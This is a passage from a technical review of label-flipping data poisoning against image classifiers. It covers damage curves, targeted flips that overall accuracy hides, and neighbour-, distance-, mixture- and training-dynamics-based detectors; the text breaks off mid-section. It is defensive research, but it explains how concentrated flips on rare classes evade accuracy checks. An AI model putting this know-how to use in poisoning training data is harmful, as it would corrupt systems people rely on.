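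Mallinar and colleagues found a similar contrast on a two-class version of MNIST. A network trained for one pass through the training set approached zero test error as the set grew, even with a good share of the labels flipped. A network of the same design trained until it fitted every label did not. On photographs of house numbers showing 0 or 1, the test error of fully trained networks rose almost linearly with the flip rate, by one percentage point for each point of labels flipped, and more training images did not remove the damage. They write that nobody had yet explained why the slope should be one.

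*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) gives a partial theory for networks whose weights can take only two values. Among such networks that fit a noisy training set perfectly, a typical one has an error close to $2p(1-p)$ when the flips are independent of the images, the same expression as for the nearest-neighbour classifier. The weights of practical networks are far less restricted, so this result explains the pattern only by analogy.

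These curves clearly show that random flips reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Zhao and colleagues say that deep networks can memorise poisoned examples without much loss on the others, but that may be true of examples with a distinctive mark, such as a backdoor's trigger, rather than of random flips. Even FLIP, whose flips are far from random, fits the line fairly well. When Dey and Islam trained their network for 200 passes through the data with 3% of the labels flipped, its clean accuracy fell by about three points.

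Stopping training early is therefore a simple way to protect against random flips. The defender still has to decide when to stop, which is harder in practice than in an experiment because the test labels may be wrong too.

### The number of correct labels that remain

Rolnick and colleagues kept MNIST's correctly labelled images and added 100 randomly labelled images for each one. Since a random label is right one time in ten, about 11 in every 101 labels were correct. That is a flip rate of 89%, just below the 90% at which the correct label would be no more common than any particular wrong one. A convolutional network reached 91% accuracy, while a perceptron, which has a single layer of weights, reached 40%. On CIFAR-10, with 10 random labels for each reliable one, a deep residual network reached 85%.

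They also tested the threshold directly by skewing the random labels towards particular wrong classes, with 20 random labels for each reliable one. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one, much as the majority argument predicts. Skewing the errors towards easily confused digits did slightly less harm than skewing them towards randomly chosen digits.

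The experiment made memorisation difficult, though, because Rolnick and colleagues reused the same images. A single picture of a 4 appeared many times with conflicting labels, and no network could have fitted them all. They tested whether this mattered by comparing repeated images with fresh ones, and found almost no difference. But that test used 2,500 reliable labels, and MNIST has only enough other images to add about 23 random labels for each.

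An attacker who flips labels in an existing dataset adds wrong labels and also removes correct ones. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct labels does more damage than adding wrong ones. Their network needed about 2,000 reliable labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were 10 random labels for each reliable one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

Those figures give a rough idea of what symmetric flipping would do to MNIST's own 60,000 labels. A flip rate of 82% corresponds to 10 random labels for each reliable one and leaves about 5,500 reliable labels, more than enough. A flip rate of 88% corresponds to 50 to one and leaves about 1,200, far too few. So the practical limit for a network like the one Rolnick and colleagues used is probably in the mid-80s rather than at 90%. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each noise level, which would be harder for a defender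 who doesn't know the flip rate.

### Twenty chosen flips among a hundred labels

Paudice and colleagues damaged classifiers at a flip rate far below the 50% limit for two classes. Their training-set size, type of classifier and choice of flips all made the attack easier.

A training set of 100 images has only about 50 of each digit, and any particular style of 1 or 7 may appear only a few times. A handful of flips can then leave that style with more wrong labels than correct ones.

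The classifier is linear, so it separates the digits with one flat boundary, and a single image can shift the whole boundary. Paudice and colleagues trained the classifier with the *hinge loss*, $\max(0,\, 1 - y\,w^\top x)$, where $y$ is +1 or −1 depending on the label and $w^\top x$ is the classifier's score. A clear 7 with a score of 5 has a loss of 0 under its correct label and 6 under the wrong one. For an ambiguous 7 with a score of 0.2, the loss rises only from 0.8 to 1.2. Flipping the clear image therefore adds 15 times as much loss, and training has to move the boundary a long way to reduce it.

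Which labels are flipped matters because the majority thresholds assume that wrong labels are spread evenly within a class, and an attacker can concentrate them. If 1,200 of MNIST's 4s are relabeled "9" at random, about 20% of every kind of 4 is mislabeled and a majority learner is unharmed. If the attacker picks all 1,200 from a group of 2,000 open-topped 4s, 60% of that group is mislabeled and a majority learner would call them all 9s.

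Paudice and colleagues don't report results for the same classifier under random flips, so their experiment can't show how much each factor contributed. Xiao and colleagues' results on 4s and 9s give some indication, since their best attack on an SVM with a curved boundary needed a little under half as many flips as random choice. The sixfold increase in error may also be less severe than it sounds. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) reports 99.1% accuracy for an undefended classifier on the two digits that Paudice and colleagues used. Six times an error of 0.9% is 5.4%, which would still leave most digits correctly classified, although a classifier trained on only 100 images presumably started from a higher error.

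Rosenfeld and colleagues considered a stronger attacker, who picks a separate set of flips for each test image. On Dogfish, a task of telling dogs from fish, this attacker could push an undefended classifier's accuracy below 1%. No single poisoned training set would lower accuracy that far, because flips that cause an error on one image may not cause an error on another. The figure is best read as the share of test images that would still be classified correctly if an attacker targeted each one separately.

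### Accuracy against flip rate in recent experiments

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured the damage from random label flips on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. They trained on 8,000 images and tested on 2,000. Their models included logistic regression (also called softmax regression) and a linear SVM, which both draw flat boundaries between classes, and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees.

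| Dataset and classifier | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1% | 87.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.0% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 79.1% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 94.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0% | 81.1% | 79.8% | 78.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.7% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.4% |

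At a flip rate of 20%, the linear classifiers lost 5 to 7 points of accuracy, compared with the 20 that a model that memorised every label would lose. They have nearly as many weights as there are training images, so they can probably fit some of the wrong labels but not all. The forest lost less than a point. Each of its trees may memorise wrong labels, but the trees differ, so their mistakes tend not to coincide and the vote recovers the majority label. Nakkiran and Bansal found that single decision trees grown until they fitted every label reproduced the flips on new data.

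Khan and Abusaqer used one fixed random seed and 2,000 test images, so a difference of half a point could easily be chance. The SVM's slight recovery on Fashion-MNIST between 10% and 20% is presumably chance too. The gap between the forest and the linear classifiers is too large to dismiss as chance.

In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about random forests. They classified malicious programs into seven families, flipping from 10% to 100% of the labels. The performance of an SVM and a multilayer perceptron, a plain fully connected network, held almost steady until about 60% of the labels were flipped. The random forest's performance fell almost linearly from the start, as did that of a convolutional network given each program as a 64-by-64-pixel image. MobileNet, a compact convolutional network,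 did slightly better.

This ranking may not apply to ordinary images. The picture-like inputs are sequences of program instructions, and the largest family has 4,360 examples while the smallest has 53. The paper also describes the attack inconsistently, placing the flips in the test set in one passage and in the training data in others. Flipped test labels would lower any good classifier's measured accuracy linearly, so the SVM's flat curve suggests that the flips were in the training data. The forest result should still be replicated before anyone relies on it.

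Two 2026 studies cover more modern image classifiers. *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* tested classifiers on medical images at symmetric flip rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. Its proposed classifier ends in a small quantum circuit that can express only fairly smooth functions, which makes scattered wrong labels hard to fit. With 50% of labels flipped, its accuracy on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, was 89.8%, compared with 58.0% for the best competing method. On a set of organ scans, the accuracies were 82.3% and 61.7%. A 50% flip rate is far below the majority limit for these datasets, so the low scores probably reflect memorisation of wrong labels rather than a lack of information in the labels.

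The advantage was largest for symmetric flips at high rates. At a 10% rate, the new classifier led on only four of the six datasets. When the researchers made ambiguous images more likely to be mislabeled, they no longer claimed the classifier was better than the alternatives. These errors follow the gradual change from one class to another, so a smooth function can fit them too.

*Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) found a similar difference in models that included vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute how the patches relate. For these models, the pattern of errors affected accuracy more than the architecture did. Random label errors lowered accuracy by 1.46% on average, and the models differed by less than one percent. When confusion between similar classes made 15% of the labels wrong, the most accurate model lost 5% on average and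 another lost 6.3%.

### Damage that overall accuracy hides

All of these curves show accuracy over every class at once, which is a poor measure of targeted flipping. If a source class makes up a share $\pi_s$ of the test images and the attack causes the classifier to misread a further share $d$ of them, overall accuracy falls by

$$\Delta = \pi_s\, d,$$

provided that the other classes are unaffected. On MNIST, misreading a fifth of the 4s costs 0.1 × 0.2, or two points. A classifier that had scored 98% would now score 96%, although its accuracy on 4s had dropped by 20 points. Even if it misread every 4, overall accuracy would fall by only about ten points.

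Damage to a class is harder to notice in overall accuracy when the class is rare. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a convolutional network classified vehicle sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time. About 84% of the recordings were of cars and under 3% were of trucks. After Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars, changing only 0.5% of all labels, the network classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, but overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

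Dahme's numbers are not entirely consistent. The preprint reports that the unpoisoned network misclassified almost no trucks as cars. If that network recognised most trucks, losing nearly all of them after poisoning should have lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points, but accuracy didn't fall. A network that already did badly on trucks would explain the discrepancy, since labelling every image a car would score about 84% on this dataset. The heaviest attack also flips 192 truck labels, although the training set reportedly contains only about 182 trucks. These problems don't affect the upper limit on the visible loss, which follows from arithmetic, but they make it less certain that 48 flips destroyed a working truck detector.

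A defender with trustworthy test labels can detect this damage by computing accuracy for each class, or by counting how often each class is mistaken for each of the others. Khan and Abusaqer also report macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight. That helps when the attacked class is rare, but MNIST's ten digits are about equally common, so damage to one digit still has only a small effect on the average.

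*Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026) studied a model that locates defects on steel surfaces. Falsifying the labels in less than 12% of the training data could seriously distort the model's estimates of how large and how critical the defects were. Tampering with the images had little effect, even when done to more than half of a class's samples. The 12% isn't directly comparable with the flip rates above, because object detection labels normally include a box around each object as well as its class, which gives an attacker more to falsify than in MNIST.

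## Can wrong labels be found by comparing images with one another?

A 4 labelled "9" still looks like a 4, so the training images most similar to it are mostly other 4s. Unless the attack has flipped a very large share of the labels, most of those images are correctly labelled "4", which suggests that the "9" is wrong. Several detectors use this by comparing images directly, without needing a classifier, which might memorise the wrong labels if trained on them. Their success depends largely on how they measure the similarity between two images.

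### From images to features

To compare images, a detector represents each one as a list of numbers, called *features*. Each list is a point in a *feature space*, where similar images should lie close together.

The simplest features are the pixels themselves, 784 numbers for an MNIST digit. The distance between two digits is then the Euclidean distance between their pixel values. This works fairly well on MNIST because its creators gave all the digits the same size and centred them. It works badly on photographs, since two pictures of the same dog against different backgrounds may differ at almost every pixel. Li, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, used raw pixels for MNIST but judged them unsuitable for grouping the photographs in CIFAR-10.

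*Principal component analysis* describes each image with fewer numbers. It finds the directions in which the images vary most and records each image's position along the first few dozen. This removes a lot of pixel noise, though it can also remove a small stroke that distinguishes a 7 from a 1. The method doesn't use the labels, so flipping them doesn't change the result.

A frozen encoder usually gives better features for photographs. Common choices are DINOv2, which Meta trained on unlabelled images, and CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Dey and Islam used two sizes of DINOv2, which represent each image as a vector of 384 or 768 numbers. They scaled each vector to length 1, so the inner product of two vectors is their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Flipped labels can't distort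 these features either. But such encoders were trained mostly on photographs, so they may not separate handwritten 4s from 9s better than pixels do.

### Neighbours that disagree

The nearest-neighbour score is the share of an image's $k$ most similar images that carry a different label. If $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ is the set of those neighbours, leaving out image $i$ itself, then

$$d(i) = \frac{1}{k}\,\#\{\,j \in \mathcal{N}_k(i) : \tilde{y}_j \neq \tilde{y}_i\,\}.$$

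Suppose a handwritten 1 has the label "7". Of its 20 nearest neighbours, 17 are labelled "1" and three are labelled "7". Its score is the share of neighbours with a different label, 17/20 = 0.85. If its label were "1", the same neighbours would give it a score of 3/20 = 0.15. A defender who flags every image with a score above 0.5 would therefore flag this one only when its label is wrong.

The idea goes back to Wilson's *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data* (1972). Wilson deleted every sample whose label differed from the majority label of its nearest neighbours, preferably three, and then gave each new sample the label of its nearest remaining neighbour. For two overlapping bell curves and a very large number of samples, he calculated that this method would make only about 10% more errors than the best possible rule.

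Wilson's model assumes that every label is correct, so he wasn't looking for wrong ones. In his model, the deleted samples lie where the other class is more common. His rule therefore removes unusual samples as well as mislabeled ones, and it may delete a badly written but correctly labeled 4.

The score assumes that nearby images mostly share a true class and that most of their labels are right. Three neighbours may be too few. Suppose that symmetric flipping has made 20% of MNIST's labels wrong and that every image shows the same digit as all its neighbours. With $k = 3$, two or more neighbours disagree with a correct label about 10% of the time, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag about 5,000 of the 48,000 correct labels. With $k = 20$, it would flag fewer than 30. Either way, it would miss hardly any wrong labels.

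Using more neighbours also means including more distant ones, which in a real feature space are less likely to belong to the same class. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021), which introduced a neighbour-based detector called SimiFeat, calculated a lower bound on the chance of a correct decision for CIFAR-10 features of varying quality. As $k$ grew, the bound mostly rose at first and then fell, except for a set of nearly perfect features from a network trained on the true labels. So the right $k$ depends on the quality of the features, which a defender without trusted labels can't easily measure.

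SimiFeat comes in two versions. One flags an image when the vote of its neighbours contradicts its label. The other ranks the images within each assigned class and flags the lowest-ranked. It decides how many to flag by estimating the transition table from how often neighbouring labels agree. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) found that the ranking version consistently did better, with its best results under symmetric noise. But this estimate assumes that neighbours share a class, so poor features can spoil both the ranking and the cut-off.

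The score is also coarse, since with 20 neighbours it can take only 21 values. When Dey and Islam applied it to CIFAR-10 with flipped labels, 396 images tied at the maximum of 1.0 in one attack and 156 in another. A defender who could recheck only 100 images could not use the score to choose among the tied images. One remedy is to replace the count with a difference in similarity, such as an image's average similarity to neighbours with the best competing label minus its average similarity to neighbours with its assigned label.

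### Relabelling by a vote of the neighbours

Paudice and colleagues, who devised the greedy flipping attack, also proposed a defence that corrects the labels of suspicious images rather than deleting the images. For each image, it finds the $k$ nearest neighbours and their most common label. If the share of neighbours with that label is at least a threshold $\eta$, the image receives that label, and otherwise it keeps its own. The defender can repeat the procedure until no labels change.

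The 1 labelled "7" would get its "1" label back for any $\eta$ up to 0.85. Paudice and colleagues expected the defence to undo the most damaging flips, since the flipped images tend to lie far from the decision boundary, where nearly all neighbours share a label.

They tested the defence against their own attack on 1s and 7s. With 20% of the labels flipped, the defended classifier's error was very slightly higher than that of a classifier trained on correct labels. The experiment set $\eta$ to 0.5, a threshold that would matter with ten classes but has no effect with two, because the more common of two labels always has at least half the votes. In effect, the defence replaced every image's original label with the most common label among its neighbours.

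The test also gave the defender 100 correctly labelled validation images, which the attacker could not tamper with, for choosing $k$. On the breast cancer data, larger values of $k$ did better under heavy attack, while smaller values did slightly better when few or no labels were wrong. A defender who doesn't know how heavy the attack is would need those trusted images to choose $k$.

The defence made the classifier slightly worse when nobody had attacked the data. Paudice and colleagues suggest that it had changed some correct labels, though they don't count them. Wrongly changing a label does more harm than wrongly deleting an image, since it adds a wrong label to the data. They argue that the mistakes should fall about equally on both classes and so roughly cancel out. That seems optimistic for 1s and 7s. The 1s in MNIST look much alike and lie close together, while the 7s vary more, so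 an unusual 7 is probably more likely to have 1s for neighbours than an unusual 1 is to have 7s.

Li and colleagues retested the defense on the digits 0 to 4, with 2,000 correctly labeled images of each. In the largest attack, they added 4,000 mislabeled images, spread evenly over the wrong classes, so 29% of all the images had wrong labels.

| Defence | Linear SVM | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 82.7% |
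| Neighbour vote, $k = 3$ | 84.6% | 95.7% |
| Neighbour vote, $k = 10$ | 95.4% | 99.5% |

The defence found far fewer of the wrong labels with three neighbours, which is roughly what one would expect. If all the neighbours show the same digit, the chance that at least half of them are labelled correctly is about 96% for ten neighbours but only 80% for three.

On the photographs in CIFAR-10, a classifier trained after the same neighbour vote did worse than one with no defence in every attack that Li and colleagues tried, because the vote rejected so many correct labels. On a collection of newsgroup posts, it rejected about 20% of the correct labels even when there was no attack. The good MNIST result therefore depends largely on how easy it is to find similar digits.

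### Distance to class averages

A simpler detector compares each image with the average of each class. Dey and Islam compute the average feature list $\mu_c$ of all the images labelled $c$, scale it to length 1, and score image $i$ as

$$p(i) = \max_c\, f_i \cdot \mu_c - f_i \cdot \mu_{\tilde{y}_i},$$

where $f_i$ is the image's own feature list. The score is zero if the assigned class is the best match, and positive if another class matches better. On MNIST this takes only 600,000 comparisons, ten for each image, whereas comparing every pair of images takes about 1.8 billion.

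With ordinary distances instead of cosine similarities, the score is the image's distance to its assigned class's average minus its distance to the nearest average. For example, suppose each digit has two features, the length of its top bar and its slant, measured on an arbitrary scale. The average "1" has 0 for both, and the average "7" has a bar length of 3 and a slant of 4.

Suppose an upright 1 with a small bar, at (1, 0), is wrongly labelled "7". It is $\sqrt{2^2 + 4^2} = 4.47$ from the average "7" and 1 from the average "1", so its score is 3.47 and the detector flags it. A strongly slanted 1 at (1, 3), also labelled "7", is $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} = 2.24$ from the average "7" and $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} = 3.16$ from the average "1". Because it is closer to the average "7", its score is 0 and the detector does not flag it.

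Both images could easily have 17 neighbours labelled "1" out of 20, because MNIST contains plenty of slanted 1s as well as upright ones. The neighbour rule would then give both a score of 0.85. This rule can handle a class that contains several styles, whereas the class-average score assumes that each class forms one compact, roughly round cluster. But the class average is taken over thousands of images, so a few unrepresentative ones affect it far less.

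Mislabeled images are also included in the class averages, and they distort an average more when they all shift it in the same direction. Dey and Islam reduce this distortion by computing each class's average, dropping the 20% of its images furthest from that average, and averaging the rest. They chose 20% in advance and did not test other values.

### Mahalanobis distance

The slanted 1 escaped because the class-average score treats all directions alike. If slant varies a great deal among 1s, a large slant is weak evidence that an image is not a 1. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes account of this by dividing by the spread of the class:

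$$M_c(x)^2 = (x - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (x - \mu_c).$$

Here $\Sigma_c$ is the covariance matrix of class $c$, which records how much each feature varies within the class and how the features vary together. When the features are independent, the formula squares the difference in each feature, divides the square by that feature's variance, and adds up the results.

Suppose the 1s have a variance of 1 in bar length and 9 in slant, while the 7s have a variance of 1 in both. The squared distance from the slanted 1 at (1, 3) is then 1/1 + 9/9 = 2 to class "1" and 4/1 + 1/1 = 5 to class "7". The image now fits "1" better, and a detector that compares the two distances would flag the label "7".

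Some detectors measure only how far an image is from its assigned class. This test is weaker because it also flags correctly labeled images in a rare style, such as a 7 with a bar through its stem.

The covariance matrix is harder to estimate than an average. For raw MNIST pixels, it has more than 300,000 distinct entries per class. Pixels in the corners are black in practically every image, so their variance is close to zero and the matrix has no usable inverse. A defender has to reduce the number of features first or treat the pixels as independent, which they aren't. Mislabeled images can also inflate the variance of the class they are added to, which makes them look less unusual.

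### Groups within a class

Another way to handle upright and slanted 1s is to split each class into groups. *K-means* does this with repeated averaging. The defender picks a number of centres within the images that share a label, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves every centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. (The *k* here is the number of groups, not neighbours.)

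K-means groups images but doesn't score how suspicious each one is, so the defender needs another rule to flag them. It might flag images that lie far from their group's centre, belong to a small group, or belong to a group whose centre lies closer to another class. The last two rules assume that mislabelled images form their own group. They may do so if an attacker has relabelled 1,200 of the 4s as "9". Under symmetric flipping, however, the images wrongly labelled "9" are a mix of all the other digits, and k-means with two centres would more likely separate upright 9s from slanted ones than correct labels from wrong ones.

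Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, report perfect scores on MNIST for a clustering defence and for one based on distance to class means. The attack they studied adds artificial images blended from several real ones, rather than flipping labels. These images lie unusually close together near the centre of a class. Another of their defences, which also scored perfectly, flags images that are too close to their neighbours. An ordinary 4 labelled "9" is no closer to its neighbours than any other 4, so these results provide little evidence of how well the defences would detect flipped labels.

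A *Gaussian mixture* is a more flexible version of k-means. It describes each class as a weighted sum of several bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre and spread:

$$P(x \mid c) = \sum_{j} \alpha_j\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j), \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1.$$

Every image then has a probability density under each class's mixture. An image is suspicious if its density is higher under another class's mixture than under that of the class it is labeled with.

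Li and colleagues built their own defence on this. They fit a mixture model to the images under each label, which groups the images into clusters. They then check each cluster for poisoning by considering three options: leaving it alone, moving out the images that another class explains better and refitting the cluster to the rest, or dissolving it and reassigning all of its images. They make whichever single change most improves a score, the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), and repeat until no change helps. They treat every image that ends up in another class as mislabeled.

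The BIC is the number of parameters times $\tfrac{1}{2}\log n$, minus the log-likelihood of the $n$ images. Lower is better, so it favors mixtures that fit the data well with few clouds. On MNIST, Li and colleagues treated the pixels as independent, so each cloud has 784 means and 784 variances. With 14,000 training images, dissolving a cloud reduces the parameter term by about 7,500. If the cloud holds 100 images, dissolving it lowers the BIC unless their log-likelihoods fall by more than about 75 each on average.

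The defence needs neither a flip rate nor trusted labels. In the heavy MNIST attack above, it brought the linear SVM's accuracy back to 94.4% and the ResNet's to 98.7%, slightly below the neighbour vote with $k = 10$. Li and colleagues point out that this $k$ was chosen using correctly labelled images. On CIFAR-10, where the neighbour vote failed, the mixture defence lost only about two points of accuracy under the strongest attack. However, it used features from the classifier that the attack had poisoned, so it still depended on the suspect labels in that test.

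Like Wilson's rule, it removes correct examples that fit two classes about equally well. It discarded 789 emails from a set that nobody had attacked. A classifier trained without them did slightly better on the test set, so these false alarms aren't always harmful.

### Wasserstein distance

The *Wasserstein distance* compares whole collections of images rather than individual images. It is the least work needed to move one collection onto the other, where the work of each move is the weight moved times the distance it travels. People often describe it as the effort needed to reshape one pile of earth into another.

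On its own it gives one number for a dataset and says nothing about which images are wrong. Just, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *LAVA*, found a way to get a score for each image. They compare the suspect training set with a smaller set of images whose labels they trust. The cost of moving a training image $x$ with the label $y$ to a trusted image $x'$ with the label $y'$ is

$$C = d(x, x') + c\,W(y, y').$$

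The first term is the distance between the two images in feature space. The second is a constant $c$ times the Wasserstein distance between all the training images labelled $y$ and all the trusted images labelled $y'$. Two labels are therefore close if their images look similar.

An image of a 1 labelled "7" is far from every trusted image when the distance combines appearance and label. The trusted 7s have the same label but look different, while the trusted 1s look similar but have a label that is far from "7". A correctly labelled 1 is close to the trusted 1s in both appearance and label.

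Computing the cheapest plan also yields a number $f_i$ for every training image, which says how quickly the total cost would grow if that image carried a little more weight. LAVA's score is this number minus its average over the other images:

$$S_i = f_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} f_j.$$

A high score means that the image increases the distance between the training set and the trusted set. The standard calculation also produces these scores, so the defender doesn't have to remove each image in turn and repeat the calculation.

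Just and colleagues gave 25% of CIFAR-10's training images random labels, and LAVA found more of them than the competing methods did. With 2,000 trusted images, it still had to remove 25,000 images, half of the training set, to catch 80% of the wrong labels. Removing half at random would have caught about 50%.

LAVA has more difficulty when classes look alike. In a separate test, Just and colleagues hid images of one class among those of another. When they put deer among trucks, 94% of the 500 images LAVA ranked as most suspicious were deer, but when they put cats among dogs, only 46% were cats.

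LAVA's main tests also used 10,000 trusted images, which few defenders have, and the features came from a network trained on those images. That network is a classifier trained without any suspect labels, so a defender could use it directly and look for images whose given labels differ from its predictions. Just and colleagues list nine methods for comparison, but none of them does this. LAVA is also slow on large datasets, so *SAVA* (2024) computes the same kind of score in batches.

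### Adaptive Label Error Detection

*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) presents ALED, a detector that combines class averages and covariances. ALED starts with a network trained on the suspect labels, so it is only partly independent of them. It uses the features from the layer just before the final classifier instead of the network's predictions. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that these features separate the true classes even when the final layer has memorised wrong labels.

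ALED first reduces the features to two numbers per image, using the line that joins the averages of the two classes and a randomly chosen direction. It then fits one bell-shaped cloud to each class with the *minimum covariance determinant*, a method that estimates the centre and spread from the most compact part of the class. In theory this can withstand almost half of the points being outliers. From the fitted clouds it calculates how likely each image is under its assigned class and under the other one. It repeats the process with ten random projections, averages the likelihoods, and flags an image if

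$$\Lambda = \frac{f_{\text{other}}(z)}{f_{\text{assigned}}(z)} > 2, \quad\text{where}\quad f_c(z) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{|\Sigma_c|}}\; e^{-M_c(z)^2/2}.$$

The likelihood depends on both the Mahalanobis distance $M_c$ and the size of the cloud. For the slanted 1 labelled "7", the squared distance was 2 to the 1s and 5 to the 7s, which alone would make the likelihood under "1" $e^{1.5} = 4.5$ times that under "7". But the 1s spread three times as widely in slant, so their density is only a third as high at the same Mahalanobis distance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, and ALED would not flag the image. For the upright 1, the ratio is about 4,450.

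Chaudhry and colleagues tested ALED on four sets of medical images, whose names end in "MNIST" but which contain no digits. They mislabeled 5% of the images at random and compared ALED with confident learning, a popular detector based on a classifier's predicted probabilities. These are averages over three runs with a DenseNet-121 that had already trained on other images:

| Dataset | ALED recall | ALED precision | Confident learning recall | Confident learning precision |
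|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 84.7% | 84.1% | 42.3% | 94.2% |
| BloodMNIST | 90.7% | 96.3% | 28.9% | 100% |
| RetinaMNIST | 46.9% | 32.2% | 14.2% | 25.5% |
| BreastMNIST | 7.4% | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |

ALED found two to three times as many wrong labels as confident learning on the first three sets, though with lower precision on two of them. Much of the gap comes from the methods' thresholds, since confident learning often ranked the images about as well but flagged very few. Neither method worked on BreastMNIST, which has only 546 training images. ALED's advantage also shrank when the networks started from random weights, presumably because their features were further from the bell shape it assumes.

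ALED handles only two classes at a time. For MNIST, a defender would have to run it once per digit, with the other nine digits grouped as the second class, and nine digits are unlikely to form a single bell-shaped cloud. The errors in these tests were also random and rare. Under a more deliberate attack, a network trained on the flipped labels can learn to place the flipped images among those of their new class. Dey and Islam found that comparing images in such a feature space could do little better than guessing.

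## Can wrong labels be found by watching a model learn them?

A network trained on partly wrong labels tends to learn the common patterns first and memorise the exceptions later. If the network is slow to predict an image's label, that label may therefore be wrong. The detectors in this section train an ordinary classifier on the labels being checked and record its output for each image. Most of them need neither a frozen encoder nor trusted labels, but they rely on a model trained partly on labels the attacker has changed.

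### Why a wrong label takes longer to learn

Deng, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *MisDetect*, explain the delay with gradients. An image's gradient $g_i$ shows how to change the weights to lower that image's own loss fastest. Training doesn't follow it, though, because each step uses the average gradient $g$ of many images. Deng and colleagues measure how much a step helps image $i$ by

$$r_i = \|g\|\cos(g, g_i),$$

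which is the length of the average gradient along the image's own. Correctly labelled images are usually in the majority and their gradients point in similar directions, so they largely determine the average.

Suppose that symmetric flipping has made 20% of MNIST's labels wrong, and that a new network gives every digit a probability of 0.1 and can't yet tell one 4 from another. A 4 labelled "4" pushes the weights for "4" up by a coefficient of 0.9 and those for every other digit down by a coefficient of 0.1. The average push on each class over all the 4s is the share of 4s with that label minus 0.1, which is 0.70 for "4" and about −0.08 for each of the others. Up to a common factor, $r_i$ is 0.74 for a 4 labelled "4" and −0.08 for a 4 labelled "9". The step lowers the loss for the correct label and slightly raises the loss for the wrong one.

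The separation is never perfect. Deng and colleagues point out that a new network has not yet fitted many correctly labelled images either, and that some of these stay hard to fit because they look unusual. For example, a 7 with a bar through its stem can have a high loss for quite a while.

### Three choices that define a detector

George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled Examples Detection Viewed as Probing Machine Learning Models*, showed that most detectors of this type amount to probing a trained model and can be assembled from the same four building blocks. Pickler and colleagues describe detectors by three choices: whether the network has trained on an image before scoring it, how to measure its disagreement with the label, and how to combine the measurements made during training.

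*In-sample* scoring uses a network trained on the whole dataset, including the image being scored. It needs only one training run, but late in that run the network may have memorised the wrong labels. *Out-of-sample* (or held-out) scoring uses a network that has not trained on the image, so it cannot have memorised that image's label. With five folds, a defender splits MNIST into five groups of 12,000 images and trains five networks, each of which scores the group left out of its training. This takes about four times as much computation as in-sample scoring, because five networks each train on 48,000 images instead of one training on 60,000.

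Pickler and colleagues found that in-sample scoring usually detected more wrong labels than held-out scoring. They suggest two reasons, which they didn't test. In held-out scoring, each network has less data to learn from, and the networks may differ in how confident they are, so that one fold's scores take up too much of the top of the combined ranking.

The main measures of disagreement are cross-entropy and the logit margin, both familiar from the first section, and prediction disagreement. If $z$ stands for an image's logits, $\hat p$ for the corresponding probabilities and $\tilde y$ for the assigned label, they are

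$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\log \hat p_{\tilde y},$$

$$\text{logit margin} = \max_{k \neq \tilde y} z_k - z_{\tilde y},$$

$$\text{prediction disagreement} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the highest logit belongs to another class} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Cross-entropy and the margin can rank images differently. Suppose a network gives a smudged 9 a probability of 0.30 for "9" and about 0.08 for each other digit, and gives another image labeled "9" a probability of 0.40 for "9" and 0.60 for "4". Cross-entropy ranks the smudged 9 as more suspicious (1.20 against 0.92). The margin ranks the other image, which is probably a 4, as more suspicious (0.41 against −1.35), because the network's best guess for the smudged 9 is still its label. Pickler and colleagues think this is why the margin does well under pair flipping, where each image has only two plausible classes.

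Some detectors use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With one set of predicted probabilities per image, it ranks images exactly as cross-entropy does. The choice between the two therefore matters only if the detector averages the values or applies a fixed threshold.

### Combining scores over training

An epoch is one pass through the training set. If $L$ is the chosen measure of disagreement and training lasts $E$ epochs, the simplest suspicion score uses only the last one:

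$$S_i = L\big(z_i^{[E]}, \tilde y_i\big).$$

The mean averages the disagreement over all epochs:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{t=1}^{E} L\big(z_i^{[t]}, \tilde y_i\big).$$

The mean-probability score averages the network's probabilities first and measures the disagreement afterwards, using logarithms of the averages as logits:

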